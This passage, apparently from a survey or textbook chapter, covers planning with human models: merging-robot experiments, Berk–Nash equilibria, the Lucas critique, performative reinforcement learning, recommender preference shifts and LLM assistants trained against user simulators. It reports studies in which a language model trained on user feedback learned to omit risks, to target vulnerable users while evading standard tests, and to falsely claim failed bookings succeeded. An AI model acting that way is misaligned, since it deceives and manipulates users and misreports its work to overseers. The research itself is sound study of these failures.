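The trap can also affect models other than neural networks. If the theory of mind had started with no weight on avoiding other cars, and the records had shown no reactions, its robot would have waited too. Swamy and colleagues say that even on-policy data might not have corrected the model. Whether the trap occurs also depends on the task. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind the driver and tried to get them to move over. Most wrong predictions had the driver leaving the lane, so the robot still chose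 the right plan. The researchers then designed the merging task so that a model would have to capture the robot's influence to do well. The results therefore show that the trap can occur, but not how often it does.

### Wrong predictions and better plans

The researchers then altered the simulated driver in eight ways, so that it no longer fitted the theory of mind:

| Driver | Change |
|---|---|
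| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in their blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of a lane if the robot angles slightly towards it |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Minds cars in their own lane more than cars beside them |
| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as hard |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in their blind spot |
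| Panicking | Has bounded controls, and stops at once if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Wants to stay in front of the robot |

The theory of mind did better at first than the more flexible network with every driver. The network caught up in most cases but never overtook it, although one would expect the more flexible model to do better eventually. The network had generous data, including records from the best plan for the altered driver where possible.

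The network's predictions were not to blame. With the aggressive driver, the theory of mind wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the robot merged in front. Given how the driver actually behaved, merging was the wrong choice over the few steps that the planner considers, but it earned more reward over the whole drive.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that over the next five steps, waiting earns 5 and merging in front of the aggressive driver earns 4. After that, the clear road is worth 3 more than following behind. A planner that looks only five steps ahead waits if its model is accurate. If a wrong model raises the value of merging from 4 to 6, the same planner merges and earns 2 more overall than it would by waiting, because the model's error cancels the planner's. A planner that looked further ahead would merge even with the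 accurate model.

The errors are not guaranteed to cancel. Swamy and colleagues warn that in another setting, a theory of mind might combine particularly badly with a short horizon, and they expect a network with the right data to do better in general. The benefit also depends on their reward function, which favours forcing a way in front of a driver who does not want to yield, and an engineer designing a real car might count that as a failure.

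The myopic, bounded-control and panicking drivers made the task easier because they were slower, which left more room to merge. When the researchers tested models trained on the original driver with these three altered drivers, the robot with the theory of mind earned more reward than before, while the network predicted badly on the unfamiliar inputs. The theory of mind also transferred better to the aggressive driver and the one with an obstructed view. Both models kept their performance with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers.

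All of these drivers are programs, and the researchers chose the alterations by guessing how real people might differ from the model. The study is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model suits real traffic, but it is good evidence that a model that predicts drivers more accurately does not always lead to better planning.

### When belief and behaviour support each other

In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, the economists Esponda and Pouzo (2016) describe the trap in general terms. They study where an agent's beliefs and behaviour can settle when it must learn the transition probabilities of its MDP from experience.

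Let $\bar P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true induced transition probabilities, with the real person in them. The machine considers a family of alternatives, $\hat P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. It knows its reward function. Let $m(s,a)$ be the long-run share of time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The misfit of a model is

$$K(m,\theta) = \sum_{s,a} m(s,a) \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\, \ln \frac{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)}{\hat P_\theta(s' \mid s,a)}$$

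The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model predicts the next state after a given action. It is zero if the prediction is exactly right. The outer sum weights each case by how often the machine encounters it. With unlimited on-policy data, maximum likelihood picks the model with the smallest $K$.

A policy $\pi$ and a long-run distribution $m$ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$, a probability distribution over $\theta$, such that:

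- **The policy is optimal for the belief.** $\pi$ is an optimal policy of the MDP whose transition probabilities are the average of $\hat P_\theta$ under $\mu$.
- **The belief fits the data.** $\mu$ gives probability only to values of $\theta$ that minimise $K(m,\theta)$.
- **The data come from the policy.** $m$ is a stationary distribution of $\pi$ in the real process, meaning that following $\pi$ with the real person keeps these shares constant.

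If the machine never takes action $a$ in state $s$, the weight $m(s,a)$ is zero, so even arbitrarily large errors about that action in that state do not increase the model's misfit.

A simplified merging robot illustrates this. Merging behind is always worth 4. Merging in front is worth 10 if the driver makes room and 0 otherwise. Drivers make room 90% of the time, so the true expected value of merging in front is 9. The robot's model has one parameter, $q$, the probability that a driver makes room.

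Suppose the robot believes that $q$ is 20%. Merging in front then seems to be worth only 2, so it merges behind. Its records contain no attempt to merge in front, so every value of $q$ fits them equally well. This meets all the conditions for an equilibrium, and the robot can keep merging behind for a million encounters without correcting its belief. Merging in front every time is also an equilibrium, because the records then raise the robot's estimate of $q$ to 90%, which makes merging in front the better choice.

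In this example, a robot that starts with too low an estimate of $q$ may never discover its error, whereas one that starts with too high an estimate merges in front, sees how often drivers refuse, and corrects itself. Underestimating people's courtesy was much safer than overestimating it for a fixed plan at the doorway, but here it is the error that can become permanent, even though the robot keeps learning.

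Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such an equilibrium, under mild conditions on the family of models. Their theorem does not cover cars' positions and speeds, which are continuous. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes with Infinite Spaces* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to many continuous problems.

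Even when a Berk–Nash equilibrium exists, a learner may not reach it, and its behaviour may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo show that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour does settle, it settles on such an equilibrium, provided that the learner gives little enough weight to the future. A patient learner must also expect to learn nothing more from any action. Otherwise it may reject an action that looks good under its present belief because it foresees that the belief will change. A robot that plans as if its current model were final, like the one in the merging task, does not look ahead in this way.

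### An untested model and a missing one

In the example with one parameter, the family contains the true model, so the problem is what Esponda and Pouzo call correctly specified. But the robot never tests the true model. If the data also single out the true model for every action, including those the policy never takes, the only equilibria are the policies that are optimal for the real process. The trap therefore arises only when some action goes untried, and trying every action now and then would remove it.

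The network in the driving study is close to this case. It took the robot's plan as an input, so it could represent a driver who reacts to the robot, and its performance improved when the researchers supplied the missing records. The match is imperfect because a neural network does not assign a probability to every possible driver. Where it has no data, its predictions depend on its earlier training and on how it extrapolates.

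A misspecified model is harder to correct. Suppose the robot now has two ways to merge in front. It can signal early and ease over, which earns 8 if the driver makes room, or cut in late, which earns 10 if the driver makes room. Drivers make room for 90% of early merges and 30% of late ones, so an early merge is worth 7.2 on average and a late one is worth 3. Merging behind is still worth 4. But the model has a single $q$ for both ways of merging in front.

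Because $10q$ is more than $8q$, cutting in late looks better than easing over whatever the value of $q$, and the robot never chooses to ease over. If it always cuts in late, $q$ falls to 30%, cutting in seems to be worth only 3, and the robot goes back to merging behind.

Suppose the robot also tries each manoeuvre at random from time to time. If it eased over and cut in late equally often, $q$ would rise to 60% and cutting in late would seem to be worth 6. The robot would then cut in late more often, which would lower $q$. The two effects balance when $q$ is 40%, where cutting in late and merging behind both seem to be worth 4. If the robot eases over in 1% of encounters, it cuts in late in 5% and merges behind in 94% at this balance. It earns just under 4 on average, whereas easing over every time would earn 7.2. Its records contain plenty of successful early merges, but a model with one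 parameter cannot separate them from the late ones.

Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which the agent's choices make the bias worse. A worker does not realise that layoffs are most common when jobs are scarce. She observes job offers only while she is unemployed, and they arrive less often than usual after a layoff. She therefore becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that she should refuse. Because she refuses fewer jobs, more of her unemployment follows layoffs, and the rate of offers she observes falls further.

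The theory of mind with an altered driver is misspecified in this sense because, for instance, no setting of its weights produces a driver with blind spots. More data moved the weights to their best fit, and the robot's reward soon levelled off. It often levelled off above the network's reward because the planner was short-sighted. The theory leaves out such a planner by assuming that the policy is optimal for the belief.

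*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to language models that learn from people's approval. In its main example, an AI can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The AI assumes that the probabilities of approval for agreeing and for correcting add up to 1. Suppose users actually approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An AI that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that correcting would get only 40%, and continues to agree. An AI that always corrects gets 90% approval and continues to correct. The AI is certain to settle on correcting only if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

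This analysis assumes that approval rates never change and that the AI's beliefs about approval can be represented by one number. To test it, Xu and colleagues also assume that a language model uses the earlier exchanges in its prompt to perform Bayesian updating. They ran six language models through repeated choices with different approval rates, and the results broadly matched the predictions. For example, when both answers usually won approval, the model settled on agreement in some runs and on correction in others. However, the prompts included only the last ten exchanges. A simple rule of repeating whatever won approval and switching after disapproval could produce a similar pattern, so the match does not establish that the models held the assumed beliefs.

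### Testing planners against learned drivers

A simulated driver used to test a planner is itself a human model, and a wrong one can make a poor planner look good. Many driving simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, and warn that this can hide planners' weaknesses and distort their ranking. No IDM driver would slow down for a robot that is still edging over from the next lane, so the simulation cannot test whether a planner can use that reaction.

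Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, measured how much the choice of simulated driver matters. They replaced the IDM cars in nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic, with a neural network trained to imitate recorded driving. The network controls the cars most likely to interact with the planner's car, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table shows scores on a set of difficult scenarios. Each score is out of 100 and combines safety, comfort and progress.

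| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and learning | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| Recorded human driver | – | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two planners that scored highest in IDM traffic fell behind two learned planners in the other kind of traffic. PDM-Closed itself uses the IDM rule to build its candidate plans, and Peng and colleagues suggest that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of the IDM cars. On randomly chosen scenarios the change was smaller, and PDM-Closed still scored higher than any learned planner, with 90.6 against 88.5 for Diffusion-Planner.

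The last row is the best evidence that the learned traffic is more realistic. It comes from replaying the human driver's recorded actions, which should rarely cause trouble if the surrounding cars behave as people do. But the row also suggests a bias toward planners that imitate recorded driving, because the learned traffic imitates it too. In the Overcooked study, the planner's clone and the proxy human had a similar advantage, because both came from the same pool of players.

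An earlier paper, *CaRL* (2025), reports that planners trained by imitation score between 85 and 90 when the other cars repeat their recorded movements, as they did in training, but have difficulty when those cars react by the IDM rule. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored about 91 in both conditions. The scores from nuPlan-R complicate this finding because they suggest that some imitation-trained planners cope well enough with reactions that resemble those of people. Their difficulty may therefore come from the IDM rule rather than from reactive traffic in general.

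Traffic that does not react at all distorts the results in a different way. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four planners in a simulator they built to reconstruct camera and laser images from recorded drives. Replaying the recorded traffic produced a higher overall collision rate than reactive traffic did, but missed some of the collisions the planner's own car caused. In the reactive version, each car follows its recorded path until something blocks it, then brakes by the IDM rule.

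The pedestrians in this simulator come closer to a learned human model. Li and colleagues used recorded crossings to estimate the probability that someone steps into the road, based on factors such as the gap to the nearest approaching car, whether that car is giving way and how long the person has already waited. Few cars in the recordings gave way, so the researchers assumed a value for the strength of that factor. A planner that stops for pedestrians in this simulator will therefore learn how people respond to a car giving way only to the extent that the assumption is right.

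## People who change in response to the machine

The simulated driver in the merging task followed one rule throughout, and the robot had trouble because its records contained no examples of the driver applying that rule. Real people, unlike the simulated driver, change their rule once they know how a machine behaves, so a human model that was accurate when the machine learned it can become wrong because the machine acts on it.

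### A person who learns that the robot gives way

Suppose the robot meets the same person at the doorway many times a day for two weeks. Each meeting is one step, with the same rewards as before: 10 for getting through, −10 for a collision and −1 for waiting. In the first week, the person does not know what to expect and gives way 40% of the time. The robot's model predicts this rate exactly. Going would earn −2 on average and waiting earns −1, so the planner waits every time.

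By the second week the person has learned that the robot always gives way, so they always push on. The model's 40% is now wrong because the robot kept waiting. If the robot had gone every time, the person would have learned to give way, say 90% of the time.

| Robot's policy | Person gives way, week 1 | Average reward, week 1 | Person gives way, week 2 | Average reward, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
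| Always wait | 40% | −1 | 0% | −1 |
| Always go | 40% | −2 | 90% | 8 |

The model predicted −2 for going in both weeks, so it ranked waiting first. Going would actually have averaged 3 per meeting over the two weeks.

The human policy now needs a third argument, $\pi_H(h \mid s; \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the machine's policy. The induced MDP therefore depends on $\pi$, which violates a condition of the best-response proof.

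Refitting the model after the second week makes waiting look even better, since the estimate falls from 40% to zero. Random experiments do not help much either, although they would have freed the merging robot with a correctly specified model. If the doorway robot goes once in a hundred meetings, it runs into someone who expects it to wait, and the collision makes going look like a bad idea again. Going helps only if the robot does it regularly enough for the person to learn to expect it.

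### The Lucas critique

Economists had met the same problem by the 1970s, when governments compared policies by simulating them in statistical models fitted to past data. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that the behaviour in those models came from people doing their best under the old policy. A new policy would change what was best for them, and so change the model. He proposed writing the economy as

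$$y_{t+1} = F\big(y_t,\, x_t,\, \theta(\lambda),\, \epsilon_t\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is what the government does, $\epsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ describes how people behave. The usual models held $\theta$ constant. Lucas made $\theta$ depend on $\lambda$, the rule the government follows.

One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they attribute part of the rise to real demand and produce more. If sellers expect 2% inflation and get 5%, output goes up, and records from such a period show a dependable link between inflation and output. If a government relies on that link and holds inflation at 5%, sellers come to expect 5%, and output returns to its trend.

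Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that good forecasts under the old policy are no evidence about a new one. Likewise, a human model's high score on held-out records is no evidence that it will predict how people respond to a new robot policy. Lucas also thought that people's responses become predictable only when they understand the rule they are responding to. If so, a robot that follows a simple, visible rule would be preferable to one whose planner computes a new policy every night.

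### Putting the person's learning into the state

If people change by learning from what they see, the planner can keep track of what they have learned. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) adds the person's current beliefs, skill or goal to the state. The transition probabilities then describe how the world changes and how the person's beliefs change after each observation. As with the warehouse worker's hours, this restores an ordinary MDP, as long as the way the person learns stays the same. At the doorway, the extra variable would be how strongly the person expects the robot to wait, and a planner looking two weeks ahead would find that going yields more total reward than waiting.

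Because beliefs can't be recorded directly, Tian and colleagues assume that people act almost optimally given what they believe at the time. They then fit a neural network that predicts how those beliefs must have changed to produce the recorded actions. To make this tractable, they approximate the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic.

Researchers tried the method on people steering a robot arm with hand gestures, after altering the software so that the arm drifted to one side. Twelve people supplied the data by learning to use the arm unaided. Ten others used it both with and without a robot teacher, which mixed its own commands equally with theirs. The teacher exaggerated the drift at first, so that people noticed it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal with the teacher than without ($p = 0.001$), though they did not feel they had improved. Each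 person spent only about three minutes in each condition, so the study shows that such a plan can work on real learners but gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

The model assumes that people ignore the robot's actions when they choose their own and react only to the resulting state. It cannot represent someone who reads in the manual that the robot always yields and so keeps going the first time they meet it.

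### Committing to a policy

In a multi-view decision process, the person knows the machine's policy from the start. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) gives both parties the same reward but different beliefs about how the world works. The machine's beliefs are correct. It commits to a policy $\pi$, and the person picks the policy that would be best if their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs were true. The machine chooses $\pi$ to maximize expected reward under the true probabilities, taking the person's response into account.

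Value iteration no longer solves this problem. It works backwards, choosing the best action in each later state without regard to how the person got there. But the machine's commitments about later actions affect what the person does now. Suppose a robot and a person are both heading for a doorway. Once the person is in it, the robot does better to wait, so value iteration always has it wait, and a person who foresees this pushes on. If the robot could believably commit to going anyway, the person would hold back, and the robot would never have to carry out the commitment.

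Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the best commitment may depend on the history of earlier states, and that finding it is NP-hard. At each step, their approximate algorithm takes each action the person might choose and finds the machine's best mixture of actions that would make the person prefer that action. It then keeps the best of these mixtures.

The experiment used a simulated car with a driver who overestimates the risk of accidents in the fast lanes and can override the machine with some effort, which counts against the result. A machine that modelled the driver's mistake did much better than one that modelled the driver as judging the risk correctly. When overriding took little effort, the second machine did worse than one that simply drove as the driver wanted, because the driver kept overriding it and the effort added up. The first machine was given the driver's beliefs, though,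 and learning them from behaviour would add a source of error.

### Stable and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning makes no assumption about why people respond. The idea comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which deals with predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends it to MDPs whose transitions and rewards depend on the policy in use. Let $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ be the value of running policy $\pi$ in the environment that policy $\pi'$ produces.

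- **A stable policy** is a best policy for the environment that it brings about itself: $\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}$.
- **An optimal policy** earns the most after the environment has responded to it: $\pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi}$.

In the second week at the doorway, always waiting is a stable policy because waiting is the best response to someone who always pushes on. Always going is also stable, and it earns 9 more per meeting. Repeated retraining from the 40% model ends at always waiting, through the same loop of acting, recording and refitting that kept the merging robot waiting.

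An optimal policy may not be stable at all. In a doorway version of an example by Mandal and colleagues, a robot gives way in a share $w$ of meetings. Going first earns $0.5 + 0.2w$, because people put up with a robot that is often polite, and giving way earns $0.5 - 0.2w$. The average is

$$0.5 + 0.2\,w\,(1 - 2w)$$

which peaks at 0.525 when $w$ is a quarter. At that point going earns 0.55 and giving way only 0.45, so a planner that treats people as fixed stops giving way. The goodwill disappears and the reward falls to 0.5, where retraining stays.

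Retraining may also fail to settle. Mandal and colleagues prove that it converges if people respond smoothly enough and the planner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. With ten states and a discount factor of 0.9, their proof requires a penalty weight above about 3.8 million times $2\epsilon_r + 50\epsilon_p$, where $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_p$ measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the machine. A much smaller weight can be enough in practice. In their simulation, a learner steered a shared character around a grid, and simulated partners could overrule it. Retraining settled with a weight of 1 when the partners adjusted gradually, but not when they switched sharply from one response to another.

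People also take time to adjust. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the deployed policy, and considers deploying the same policy several times before retraining.

The earlier methods all aim at a stable policy, as Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Their method is the first proven to reach an optimal policy in polynomial time. It tries pairs of slightly different policies, measures the reward of each after the environment has responded, and moves in the better direction. With real people, each measurement would require changing the machine's behavior and waiting for everyone to adjust.

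Improving the policy in small steps can also lead away from the best policy. Suppose the share of people who give way at the doorway rises from 0% to 90% in proportion to $g$, the share of meetings in which the robot goes. The average reward is then $18g^2 - 9g - 1$. It is $-1$ when the robot always waits, falls until the robot goes a quarter of the time, and rises above $-1$ only once the robot goes more than half the time. Chen and Huang's guarantee relies on a bonus for acting at random, which rules out such dips because it is large compared with people's response. The policy found is optimal for the reward with the bonus included.

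### Robots trained for the wrong kind of learner

A model of how someone learns can be as wrong as a model of how they act. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured the harm such errors cause in a gambling task with four slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person names a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees whether it pays. The robot therefore controls what the person can learn, and must work out from their requests which machine is best.

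The simulated people followed one of six strategies:

- **Greedy:** usually name the machine with the best record, and occasionally a random one.
- **Win-stay:** stick with a machine that has just paid, and otherwise switch.
- **Thompson:** name each machine as often as it is likely to be the best.
- **Upper limit:** favour machines that might still turn out to be good, with some noise.
- **Gittins:** a nearly optimal way of learning.
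- **Informed:** already know the best machine and usually name it.

Chan and colleagues trained one robot for each strategy and paired every robot with every person. The table shows how much reward each robot added compared with the person playing alone.

| Person | Robot for greedy | Robot for win-stay | Robot for Thompson | Robot for upper limit | Robot for Gittins | Robot for informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
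| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

For the first four people, who all learn imperfectly, half of the 20 mismatched pairings with a robot helped and half did harm. The robot trained for a greedy learner helped all four, but the greedy learner did worse with every other robot. The robot trained for a Gittins learner did the most widespread harm. Chan and colleagues write that it hurt performance "across the board", though their figures show a gain of 0.74 with the upper-limit learner. No robot helped the Gittins learner, who had little left to gain. Even the matching robot did slight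 harm, because its training was only approximate.

Assuming that the person already knows what they want was a serious mistake with three of the four imperfect learners. The paper gives a simple example of why. A robot that always plays the machine the person has named most often does well with someone who already knows which machine is better. But a greedy learner who has bad luck early on with the better machine will name the other one. The robot then keeps playing that one, so the person never gets the evidence that would change their mind.

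The win-stay learner, who does poorly alone, gained the most from working with the robot. This learner's next request reveals whether the last play earned a reward, so the robot can in effect see the rewards and do the learning itself. The team's performance depended more on how much people's actions revealed than on how well they learned. All six of these people are short programs, and it is an open question which of them most resembles a real person.

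### When changing people raises the reward

A planner with a model of how people change will change them whenever that raises its reward. The robot that always goes at the doorway collides with the person in 60% of their meetings in the first week, until the person learns to get out of its way. The reward function penalizes the collisions but has no term for the change in the person's behavior.

Tian and colleagues saw this in a simulation that rewarded a robot arm for putting an object in the right tray with little intervention, while the simulated person wanted a different tray. The robot pushed hard at first, until the person came to want the right tray too, because changing the person's goal saved effort later. A robot whose model treated the person's goal as fixed eventually did as the person commanded. The first robot's choice of tray was better in this case, but Tian and colleagues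 warn that if people have a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the robot may influence them in ways nobody intended.

Recommender systems have the same incentive on a larger scale. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by engagement, then rescored the same choices by the tastes users started with and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

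| Recommender | Engagement | By initial tastes | By undisturbed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner achieved the highest engagement by shifting users towards the same set of tastes. The one-step planner also shifted them in that direction, but less, even though its objective did not reward changing users for later gain.

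Carroll and colleagues trained those planners directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to use a learned user model, so they also trained planners on one. For the long-term planner without a penalty, the learned model's estimate of the sum of the three scores was 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. Its engagement estimate was close, at 6.49 against a true value of 6.40. Most of the error was in the score by undisturbed tastes, where the estimate was 1.48 and the true value was −1.83. A company checking only engagement would have concluded that its user model was excellent. The learned model still ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one. The researchers built the simulation so that shifting users' tastes would be rewarded, so the results show how the incentive works but not how strong it is on real platforms.

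The penalty requires somebody to decide which changes are acceptable, and adding preferences to the state does not settle this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a user called Bob. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first one at −100, but seeing it would turn him into someone who scores each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, the optimal plan over more than two steps is to convert him. Scoring every step by his initial preferences avoids that, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal plan under the same rule is to keep him one. The paper compares eight such objectives. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal plan.

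A model trained on approval can learn to influence people without any explicit model of how they change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small language model on the reactions of simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

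Another of their results relies on fewer assumptions about people in general. When only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded the assistant for encouraging their worst impulses, the assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its average behaviour barely changed, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the problem. In a booking task, the assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

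## Language-model assistants trained against simulated users

The assistant that learned to report failed bookings as successes was trained with simulated users. Developers increasingly train language models this way because conversations with people are slow and expensive to collect. A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. It has the same role as the cloned cook in the kitchen experiments, so training an assistant against it is planning with a human model on a much larger scale.

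### The conversation as a decision process

The state $s$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, the action $a$ is the assistant's reply, and the person's action $h$ is their next message. The next state $s'$ is the old conversation with $a$ and $h$ added. If $\theta$ stands for what the user wants, the induced transition probabilities are simply the human policy:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a;\theta) = \pi_H(h \mid s,a,\theta)$$

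*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) also describes the user as the environment's transition function. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats user simulators as one kind of "text world model", which predicts in words the result of an action, such as a changed web page, a program's output or a person's answer.

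The state contains everything said so far, so it accounts for the user's memory of the conversation. But almost every conversation is unique, which makes the states too numerous to list in a table, so developers use reinforcement learning instead of value iteration. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the assistant holds several conversations from the same starting point, and training makes the replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely. The resulting policy usually does well with the simulator, but it is not guaranteed to be a best response.

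The assistant also has to work out the user's goal $\theta$, which the simulator receives as an instruction but the assistant does not. This hidden goal makes the problem a POMDP, as in an assistance game. The network has to learn to infer the goal from the user's messages, without explicitly computing a belief over possible goals.

The reward can be wrong too. The designer of the doorway robot could assign a numerical penalty to a collision, but nobody has a formula for a good personal statement, so developers use another language model, the judge, to score the conversation. However realistic the simulator is, the judge may favour long replies when users do not. In the simulation lemma, the simulator contributes the transition error $\epsilon_T$ and the judge contributes the reward error $\epsilon_R$.

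Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, adapt the lemma to conversations. They bound the gap between an assistant's expected total reward with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$, and with simulated ones, $J_{\text{sim}}$:

$$\left| J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}} \right| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

$H$ is the number of turns, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn, and $\delta_i$ is the average L1 distance between the real and simulated probabilities of the user's next message at turn $i$. If every $\delta_i$ is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap over five turns is at most 1.5 out of 5. The bound over 20 turns is 21, more than the maximum total reward of 20. The bound grows with the square of the number of turns because it adds up a reward for every turn. If a judge scores only the finished conversation,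 the same argument gives a bound that grows in proportion to the number of turns.

Neither version is much use in practice, because two people who mean the same thing rarely use the same words. If a person would always write "make it shorter" and the simulator would always write "please shorten this", the L1 distance between their message distributions is 2, the largest possible, even though any sensible assistant would treat the two messages alike. The bound treats them as different outcomes because each different message in a conversation creates a different state. The simulator's errors matter if they change which replies are best, and the direct way to test this is to train an assistant against the simulator and let people use it.

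### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues did this with a small open model of 3 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy against each of four simulators and kept the judges, the training algorithm and the starting model the same. All four simulators used the same underlying model, with 14 billion parameters:

- **Role-player:** the model follows an instruction to act as a user with a given goal. Most earlier work took this approach, which needs no human data.
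- **Role-player with real openings:** a real user's message opens the conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-player with personas:** the instruction also includes a randomly chosen trait, such as impatience.
- **Fine-tuned simulator:** the model learned to predict users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is behaviour cloning applied to language.

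Each training conversation had at most five user messages. Two judge models then scored it from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average.

In the test with people, 283 online participants each chose a topic from a list and worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked the better reply and continued from it.

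| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants could detect an improvement when the assistant was trained against the fine-tuned simulator, but not when it was trained against the role-player. They still preferred the untrained assistant to the improved one in about two choices out of five. They often called the improved assistant's replies personal and natural, but some found them too long.

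This study is the strongest evidence in this section about real people, because participants judged the assistants themselves. But it tested only small assistants on writing tasks. Each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so an assistant often had to respond to a history that the other one had partly written. The study therefore compares replies within a conversation, and a whole conversation with one assistant might have gone differently.

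Of the assistants trained with role-players, the participants also used only the one trained with the plainest. The fine-tuned simulator's training conversations began with real users' messages, while the plain role-player wrote its own openings, so some of the difference may come from the openings. A second test, WildBench, helps separate the effect of the openings from that of the simulator. It consists of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat. An assistant writes the next reply in each, and judge models that played no part in training check the reply against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one in 55.4% of cases. Real openings raised this to 59.9%, personas to 61.3% and the fine-tuned simulator to 68.4%. Real openings therefore account for roughly a third of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player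 on this test.

The fine-tuned simulator helped most in open-ended tasks. In creative writing, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the plain role-player. In mathematics and coding the difference was not significant, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because it comes from the same source as that simulator's training data, but the human study does not have this weakness.

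### Scores with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a proxy human, a second fine-tuned simulator trained on later conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The table shows average judge scores out of 100, with a row for each simulator used in the test and a column for each assistant, named after the simulator it trained with.

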